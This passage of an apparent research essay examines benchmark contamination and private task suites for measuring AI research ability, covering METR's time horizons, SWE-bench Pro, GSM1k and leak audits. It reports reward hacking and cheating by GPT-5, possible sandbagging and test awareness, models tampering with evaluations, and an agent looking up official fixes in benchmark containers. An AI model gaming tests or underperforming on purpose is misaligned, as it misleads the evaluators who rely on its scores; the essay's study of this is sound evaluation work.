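| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7–8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9–11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0–5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

This is strong evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to the effect of real leaks. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that recalled every entry would gain 75 points. If a model either recalls an entry or guesses, these gains imply it recalled only 4–14% of the entries. Singh also ran the adapters at reduced strength, with scaling factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and different factors could have produced different gains. The intervals don't include variation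 between training runs, because there was only one adapter for each half.

The gains persisted after rewording, unlike those on MATH. One likely reason is that the key stayed the same in every version, so the model could still look up the answer. Rewording a leaked task therefore may not make it safe if the decisive information is unchanged.

Suppose a leak raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks at its true 50% time horizon, and multiplies the odds of success on all other tasks by the same factor. With *β* = 1, the measured horizon would be 1.5 times the true one. A 10-point rise is only slightly more than one standard error on a suite of 32 tasks, so the evaluator might never notice the leak.

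### From short answers to research tasks

No experiment described so far involves a task that takes hours. The results on recitation suggest that long tasks are safer, because a model is unlikely to reproduce thousands of lines of code from memory. I would not rely heavily on this for AI R&D tasks, where a model doesn't need to reproduce any particular text.

 

The useful part of a leaked solution may be one idea, such as which optimiser to use. An agent can write its own code around that idea, run the code and fix the mistakes.

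Memorising a method could therefore matter more than memorising an answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on "semantic duplicates", texts that are worded differently from a test item but teach the model what it needs to solve that item. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, they trained on duplicates of only half the items. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while training on texts that were only similar made little difference.

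A repeat of the experiment used four duplicates of each chosen item per 10,000 examples, a rate estimated from Olmo's real training data. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half compared with clean training, although part of Olmo's gain came from the clean version getting worse.

This is essentially targeting the test, and secrecy gives little protection against it because the gains extend to items that were never leaked. Whether the gains are misleading depends on how far they carry over to other tests. Scores on a related detective test stayed flat, but the model was close to guessing on that test anyway. In the programming experiment, semantic duplicates also raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

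For AI research, the best evidence comes from experiments that give agents the method. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* measures how much of a human record's speed-up an agent recovers. If the record cut training from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reaches 9 recovers 50%. Without hints, none of the four models from 2025 averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when given pseudocode for the improvement, and 46% in the best setup when given two further descriptions too. Knowing the method more than doubled its result, but it still lost over half of the speed-up to programming errors and incomplete implementations. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none.

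Today's models are much better programmers, so they could probably gain more from a known method. They are also more likely to find the method unaided, which would make the hint less useful. A hint in the prompt also differs from training. When the researchers added documentation for a software module that the models may not have seen in training, results on the relevant task got slightly worse.

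Current models remember many published methods. Claude Fable 5, given only a paper's title, could describe specific details of the algorithm for 57% of the papers in *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems drawn from papers. Excluding those tasks changed its overall performance only modestly. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, likewise shows no strong advantage on papers published before the models' knowledge cutoffs, though its samples are small. An agent that remembers the paper still has to write the code and run the experiment.

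Evidence from bug fixing suggests the opposite. *BenchChecker* (2026) removes problems flagged as contaminated from SWE-bench Verified and recalculates the ten best scores. They fall by more than 20% on problems that take people one to four hours, and by less than 10% on shorter ones. These are relative falls, so the same loss in points looks larger when the score is low. Losing 5 points is a 20% fall from a score of 25% but about a 6% fall from a score of 80%.

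None of these studies trains a model on a method and then measures the effect on research tasks that take hours. Singh's design could be adapted to do this. One adapter would be trained on the methods behind half the tasks and a second on the methods behind the other half, and both would attempt every task. The methods would have to be unpublished, since the underlying model might already know published ones, and the evaluator would have to give them up to run the experiment.

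## Observation: public and private tasks compared on the same models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the public tasks to see how its score would change, but they can compare its scores on public and private tasks. If it does much better on the public tasks, it may have seen them during training.

The gap between the two scores has several possible causes:

$$\text{public score} - \text{private score} = D + C + \text{noise}$$

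Here *C* is the effect of contamination, and *D* is the gap that an uncontaminated model would show because one set is harder than the other. The evaluator wants to know *C* but observes only their sum. The evaluator can make *D* small by writing private tasks that closely match the public ones, or estimate *D* from models that cannot have seen either set.

### GSM1k, a matched copy

The best-known comparison of this kind used school arithmetic. GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared it with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that their employer, the data company Scale AI, commissioned and kept private.

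The researchers spent most of their effort making *D* small. Writers saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

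Zhang and colleagues then checked how well their new, private problems matched those in GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because such models solve very few problems of either kind.

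Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. Models with larger gaps tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's problems, which suggests they had memorised some of those problems. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation was probably only part of the explanation.

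The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

If a strong model scores about the same on public and private tasks, that may be only weak evidence that its training data excluded the public ones. A model that would solve 95% of a test unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points from having seen it. The comparison works best on tasks that models still often fail.

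To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k through the developers' APIs. They thought developers typically don't train on such data, but held back a small number of finished problems in case some did. If a later model did better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had held back, that would suggest a leak.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale later built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a programming benchmark of 1,865 problems in three sets (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The 731 public problems come from 11 open-source projects with licences, such as the GPL, that may deter companies from training on the code. Another 858 come from 12 similar projects, and Scale keeps these problems private to check for overfitting later. The remaining 276, the commercial set, come from the private code of 18 startups. Scale publishes scores for this set but not the tasks.

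Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the public scores. Morph, a company that sells access to AI models, copied the commercial scores in September 2026. Scale ran four of the models on both sets with the same agent software, mini-swe-agent. The intervals in the last column combine the two published margins of error.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
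| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (3.7 to 16.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (8.7 to 22.7) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (3.3 to 17.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (−2.3 to 11.9) |

All four models did worse on private code, by about 10 points on average. The drop was 10.9 points larger for GPT-5.4 than for Opus 4.6, but luck could explain much of that difference, because the margin of error is about 10 points and these are the two extremes of the four models. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was more contaminated, even though a difference in difficulty should affect both models.

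The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard calculates its margins with the binomial formula, which treats every task as independent, even though tasks from the same project are not. Scale Labs found that on some projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while on others some models solved more than half. With 11 projects in one set and 18 in the other, the choice of projects alone could account for several points of difference.

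Gaps for older models are even harder to interpret because the test conditions differed. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public set and 15.7% of the commercial set, a gap of 26 points. Scale Labs reports 23.1% and 14.9% for the same model, a gap of 8 points. The results probably differ because Scale limited some runs to 50 steps and a fixed cost, but allowed others 250 steps with no cost limit. Comparing the 41.8% public score with the 14.9% commercial score would suggest that GPT-5 loses almost two-thirds of its ability on private code.

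Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating commercial codebases, and do not present it as a measure of contamination. Faulty tasks could also contribute. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the public set. An automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Outsiders can't audit the commercial set the same way. If its share of impossible tasks were 10 points higher than the public set's, a model that solves 60% of sound tasks would score 6 points lower on it even without contamination.

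Keeping tasks private also does not help when the test environment contains the answer. According to Morph, a mini-swe-agent user reported in March 2026 that the benchmark's containers included each project's full history, where an agent could look up the official fix. Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of the 100 tasks the user tried. The maintainers fixed this within a week, but Scale has not said which version it used for its published scores.

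Comparing the public set with the 858 unpublished problems would be more informative. Both come from similar open-source projects, so *D* should be small. But the comparison would show only the effect of publishing the tasks, because the code and fixes in both sets are already on the web.

### Refitting METR's trend on private tasks

Suites of research tasks are much smaller, so removing the public tasks can leave too little data and badly distort the result, as an argument over METR's suite in May 2025 shows. abstractapplic, the HCAST contributor who explained its privacy labels, recalculated the growth of time horizons using only fully private tasks. Extrapolating from METR's full data suggested that AIs would complete month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the trend started from GPT-4o. Using only the private tasks moved those dates to mid-2039 and mid-2032. That would have meant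 that much of the measured progress depended on tasks the models might have seen.

Megan Kinniment of METR suspected that the choice of tasks had caused this, rather than their privacy. abstractapplic had removed everything outside HCAST, including SWAA, a set of tasks that take people less than a minute. abstractapplic assumed the SWAA tasks could not be very private, but METR's researchers had written them for the paper and never published them. They were also the only tasks in the suite that pre-2023 models could solve. Without them, those models had no measurable horizon, and the trend covered about two years of releases instead of six.

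Thomas Kwa then estimated how much this reduced precision. Keeping only 32 tasks widens the error bars on the trend's slope by a factor of 2.3, and using a third of the date range widens them by another factor of 3, for a total of about 6.9. When Kwa fitted the 2024–2025 trend without SWAA or RE-Bench, the 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

abstractapplic restored the SWAA tasks, and the dates became mid-2030 and mid-2029. These were about half a year and two years later than with the full suite. abstractapplic crossed out the original dates in the post and conceded that it would have been better to show METR the calculation before publishing it.

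The remaining delay is in the direction contamination would produce. As abstractapplic pointed out, later models' training data can only contain more of the tasks than earlier models' data, so leaks would make progress look faster than it is. But a delay of two years or less is small compared with an interval of more than twenty years, and the exercise doesn't show whether contamination occurred.

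### METR's check of March 2026

By March 2026 METR had a larger suite and could remove the public tasks without losing most of its data. Of its 228 tasks, 34 had public texts and solutions: 1 of 66 in SWAA, 28 of 157 in HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench. METR refitted every model's success curve on the other 194 tasks.

For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, and sometimes it rose. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

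To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model had not solved every time. There were six:

| Public task | Set | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting a scaling law from small experiments | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
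| Repairing a model's embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%. METR typically runs each task eight times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. These tasks also have a large influence on the result because they are among the longest in the suite, and there are few others to determine where the curve falls to 50% for a model this capable. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each RE-Bench task appears to be its own family and so counts in full, while a task from a family of 20 has a weight of 0.22.

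METR asked Anthropic about the jump, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. RE-Bench tasks require the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at such tasks, including others reported in Anthropic's documentation for the model. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

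This is plausible, and the other models' results support it. If the RE-Bench solutions had spread across the web, other developers' recent models should have shown a similar drop, and they did not. The cause is therefore probably specific to Opus 4.6 or Anthropic, but it is still unclear. Simple checks for memorised text can miss a memorised method, and Anthropic's denial covers the tasks themselves, not practice on similar ones. Anthropic also chose and ran the other optimisation tasks.

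A more basic weakness of the check is that it removed a whole type of task. All five RE-Bench tasks were public, so excluding public tasks removed RE-Bench along with any leaks. A model that is good at optimisation would therefore have a lower private-only horizon even if nothing had leaked. METR could separate these explanations by writing private optimisation tasks of similar length and testing whether Opus 4.6 does equally well on them. Until then, 7 hours 11 minutes is not clearly a better estimate of its research ability than 11 hours 59 minutes, because the lower figure leaves out some of the suite's most research-like tasks.

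Curve fitting accounts for some of the difference. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also tried to correct for errors in the estimated task lengths by adding more error, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero error. After this correction, Opus 4.6's private-only horizon was still 23% to 30% below its full horizon under the four types of curve for which METR could calculate both. The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it does not depend on one choice of curve.

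### Looking for the test in the model's output

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can look for the test itself in the model's output. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, did this in November with four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They call contamination "benchleaking" and targeting "benchmaxxing".

Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but turned off the settings that make it stop after answering. The model then went on to write more questions and answers. They searched this text for other items from the same test that had not been in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the full question, any options or background text, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitals and spacing.

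They repeated this on 20 public benchmarks, then recalculated each model's average with every leaked item marked wrong. The first four rows below show the share of items leaked on selected benchmarks.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
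| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, a model from Baidu, dropped from first place to last. It wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This copying is much stronger evidence of training on the benchmark than a gap in scores is, because a difference in difficulty can't explain the copying.

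The adjusted averages are less reliable than the matches. They assume that the model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't seen it before, which lowered ERNIE's GSM8k score from 91.2% to 17.2%. A model this capable would almost certainly solve more school arithmetic than that without leaked items. The audit may also miss leaks, because a model can benefit from items it never reproduces. Some matches don't indicate a leak. All four models reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that sees one can guess the other.

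Qin and colleagues also looked for signs of leaks in agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of tasks that an agent completes by running commands. The agent has no access to the tests that grade its work, though the benchmark's makers host the dataset online. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker had reported earlier that month that Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, wrote out rules found only in these hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the original rule.

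Qin and colleagues repeated part of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It wrote out apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. They then wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. On 34 of 66 tasks, it listed rules it had never been given, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. On one task, to write a harmony in the style of Bach, it listed the exact ranges the hidden tests allowed for all four voices.

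An automatic judge did the counting, and some of these rules may be good guesses, since voice ranges in Bach's style are fairly conventional. Following an old rule after the task has changed is harder to explain as a guess. This part of the audit is more relevant to evaluators of research ability, because knowing what the scoring program checks can help an agent even if it has never seen a solution. Private tasks should therefore have private scoring programs.

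### What a gap cannot show

Qin and colleagues' other experiment shows how easily the effect of harder tasks can be mistaken for contamination. DeepSWE is a public set of 113 programming tasks. Epoch AI notes that its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the relevant projects, which limits contamination. A second benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

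Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be overfitted to familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The two models lost similar amounts, 13.3 and 15.8 points, as one would expect if the tasks had become harder or if both developers had trained on such tasks to a similar degree. Human results on both versions would help to decide between these explanations, as they did for GSM1k.

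Targeting is a harder problem because it may produce no gap between public and private scores. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks of the same type as an evaluator's, and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 65% on both the public and private tasks. The gap stays at zero. In the MuSR experiment described earlier, training on reworded versions of half the puzzles raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to at least 86%. Even with a perfect score on the first half, the gap between the halves would have been at most 14 points, which is less than the rise of at least 20 points on the puzzles that had never leaked.

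*How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could do this to METR's suite. The paper on HCAST has an appendix that describes every task, in order of length. Among tasks of the lengths that mattered most in 2025, the majority were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate practice tasks on those topics or buy them from a data company. There were so few tasks in that range that solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. The essay does not accuse developers of training on these skills to improve their METR results, since they have commercial reasons to do so.

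The choice of training topics could also shorten a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, and its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because of its dangers. This is a guess, but if it is correct, that choice lowered a figure that many readers took as a measure of general ability.

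METR staff replied mainly to a different criticism, that the exponential trend was a product of the logistic curve. One employee, speaking personally, fitted straight lines instead and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to tasks being spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of length and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. The essay's author largely accepted this but still considered the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities the greater risk. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with some of the essay but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the top reasons people read too much into time horizons.

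Evaluators could make it harder for developers to target a suite by keeping its topics secret as well as its tasks. But readers need to know the topics to judge whether the suite resembles real research, and a developer that wants a model to be good at AI research would train it on many of the same skills anyway.

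## Records of use: how private AI research suites are built and how they go stale

The comparisons in the last section used METR's suite as it stood on one date. But METR has had to keep adding harder tasks because new models soon solve the old ones. The suite's public record runs from March 2025 to November 2026, which is long enough to see what such tasks cost and how quickly they become too easy.

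### Writing and timing the tasks

Each METR task has to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. It also has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR can't make long tasks by joining short ones together. METR doesn't count solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide up the problems. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new fault.

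These conditions also make the tasks different from most jobs. The people METR hires usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and they start without the background knowledge an employee would have. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new recruit or a freelancer, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert in the job would need. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) added that most projects lasting months require collaboration, and none of its tasks do. It is therefore unclear what a model with a three-year horizon could accomplish.

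Human baselines are a large expense. The original suite's baselines took 2,529 hours, and METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselines by May 2025. If most of that money paid for those hours, an hour cost about $60. At that rate, timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive:

| Length of task | One attempt | Three attempts at each of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60 | $5,400 |
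| 8 hours | $480 | $43,200 |
| 16 hours | $960 | $86,400 |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | $10,020 | $901,800 |

The real cost would be higher because METR also pays for failed attempts, which its average excludes, and because experienced AI researchers charge more than $60 an hour. METR valued the time of NanoGPT speedrun contributors at $150 an hour. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

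Averaging only the successes also makes hard tasks look too short, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to take account of failed human attempts, which raised them by 28–47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

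The growth rate is much more robust. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all tasks by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. The trend would, however, be too flat if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this but has asked METR for its data, which would settle the question.

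### Running a model through the suite

METR first uses its development tasks to choose the agent software (its own or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex) and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the test tasks. The roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in theory, but the computing setup breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and staff have to check whether the model used up its token allowance before it could finish.

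Repeating each task six times costs little, but adds less information than one might expect. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that its chance of success on the mixed tasks was one half. The variance between tasks is then 1/6, and chance within tasks adds 1/12 for a single run. With *m* runs on each of *n* tasks, the standard error of the average is

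$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12m}\right)}$$

Going from one run to six reduces the standard error by 15%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than 18%. Writing 38% more tasks would give the same reduction as the six runs but would cost far more.

METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. When METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning, the AI found many cases of cheating, according to METR's summer *Progress Report* (2025).

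The same review helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. That possibility has since become harder to dismiss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the following winter describes AI systems as typically aware when they are being tested. By then, METR had begun to study whether they could tamper with evaluations. Keeping the tasks secret does not protect against deliberate underperformance, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

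### How the suite filled up

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best model it tested could do tasks that took people about an hour, and most of the tasks used to calculate the horizon took people eight hours or less. That comfortable margin lasted less than a year. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes.

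| Date METR added the model | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks of 8 hours or more in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 14 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | 14 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 14 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 31 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR adds its warning about readings above 16 hours | 31 |

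In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It reported that this noticeably narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, mainly because of the added long tasks. But the winter progress report, which runs to the end of February, already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In April the journalist Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. METR posted its 16-hour warning on 8 May, eleven weeks after it added Opus 4.6.

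Horizon estimates become unreliable well before a model solves every task, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 31 longest tasks took exactly eight hours, then by the simplified formula from the first section, *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 80% of them. With 31 tasks, the 95% interval around 80% runs from 66% to 94%, which corresponds to horizons of roughly 15 to 130 hours. Some of the tasks are longer than eight hours, which narrows the range, but the calculation leaves out errors in the human times, which widen it.

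Near the top of the scale, a few faulty tasks can also determine the result. If two of the 31 tasks were impossible, a perfect model could solve only the other 29 (94%), and the formula would give it a horizon of 116 hours, the highest any model could reach.

The problem is worse for high reliability. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Three hundred is about how many tasks a model must pass without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

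Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizon estimates. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to write and how long it thinks they take, and those errors shift every model's estimate in the same direction. METR can therefore be fairly sure that one model is better than another while having little idea whether the better model's horizon is 15 hours or 60.

### From a full suite to a handful of tasks

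With its main suite nearly saturated, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June on only 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on R&D, to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. Finding that limit requires tasks the model can't do, because success only shows that the model is at least as capable as the tasks demand.

Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate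 frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement drew on the trend in earlier models and a little additional evidence from Anthropic.

By September, Anthropic's information had become one of the main sources. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on that information and on its own earlier findings about trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff who tracks AI R&D. METR had ten business days of access to the model through an API, with its reasoning visible, and used a small number of its own tests to complement the other evidence:

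- Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public speedrun
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning

METR similarly based its judgement that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a questionnaire and a researcher interview. It recorded these observations of an early snapshot of the model on 23 September, almost seven weeks before publishing them. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but thought this unlikely.

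Even if METR has never published the exact constraints of the Budget task, most of what an agent needs for it is public. METR's April analysis of the original competition counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The public history includes each record's code changes, a description and the sources the contributor cited. Anyone can also run models on the competition for practice. Prime Intellect, the company behind *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, has made 153 attempts with 18 models at another version of the competition, which concerns the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training). A developer could do the same and train its next model on the successful attempts.

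The contamination matters less when comparing two Anthropic models, because both could have learned from the public records. It would still favour the newer model if its training data included more of those records or if Anthropic had given it more practice. "Substantial step" is therefore a reasonable description of how well Mythos 5.2 can speed up this kind of training run, but one public competition is a narrow basis for a claim about checkable tasks in general. METR also relied on other evidence, but that evidence came from Anthropic.

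The time an agent gets also affects such results. In Prime Intellect's runs, where a lower score is better, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were close after 24 hours, at 3,010 and 3,045. Their final scores were 2,726 and 2,920, but Fable 5's best attempt lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's only 2.9. An evaluator with ten business days of access can't run many agents one after another for nine days each, and may miss improvements that appear late.

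### The tasks of November 2026

METR responded to saturation with the much longer tasks in its 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025 and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly about every four months from 2024.

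Newsroom America describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates, and it is hard to time a person on a project that lasts for weeks. If METR estimated most of them, an error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the growth rate. Timing errors barely changed that rate in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR's figure of about 15% public tasks dates from March and describes the older suite, so the share of private tasks may also be different now.

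METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. In another, described in the first section, they designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If models could design good evaluations, METR could refill its suite with little human effort whenever a new model solved the old tasks. For now, people still have to do much of that work.

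Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended work. Such tests leave more room for disagreement than those a program can mark consistently, because two researchers may not agree on whether a proposed evaluation is useful.

### What developers report about their own suites

Developers face the same problem inside their companies. A developer can test extensively, as Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores show, and can keep its best tasks hidden from outsiders. But it is hard to tell from the number of benchmarks how many still distinguish between the strongest models.

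Developers' public system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, now put less weight on single tests. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, according to *Section 2* of an online guide to the model's system card. The policy puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a threshold in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also requires Anthropic to discuss how a significantly more capable model affects its previous risk report.

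Saturation makes this change hard to avoid. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Once a model passes, the developer has to find harder tasks or decide on other grounds, such as its researchers' opinions, which are even harder for outsiders to check than a score.

In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the acceleration of its internal AI R&D was in line with current trends, and cited METR's external testing as consistent with this. But METR's assessment relied heavily on information from Anthropic, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than if METR had reached the same view from its own tasks.

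Internal tests also change while they are in use. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of Anthropic's internal version of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. The mistake was minor, but it shows that two scores on an internal suite are comparable only if the company used the same version for both.

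### Tasks made from new research

An evaluator can also take tasks from research that the model has not seen. These tasks are realistic and known to be solvable because researchers have already worked on them and solved them, and the model's results can be compared with the published ones.

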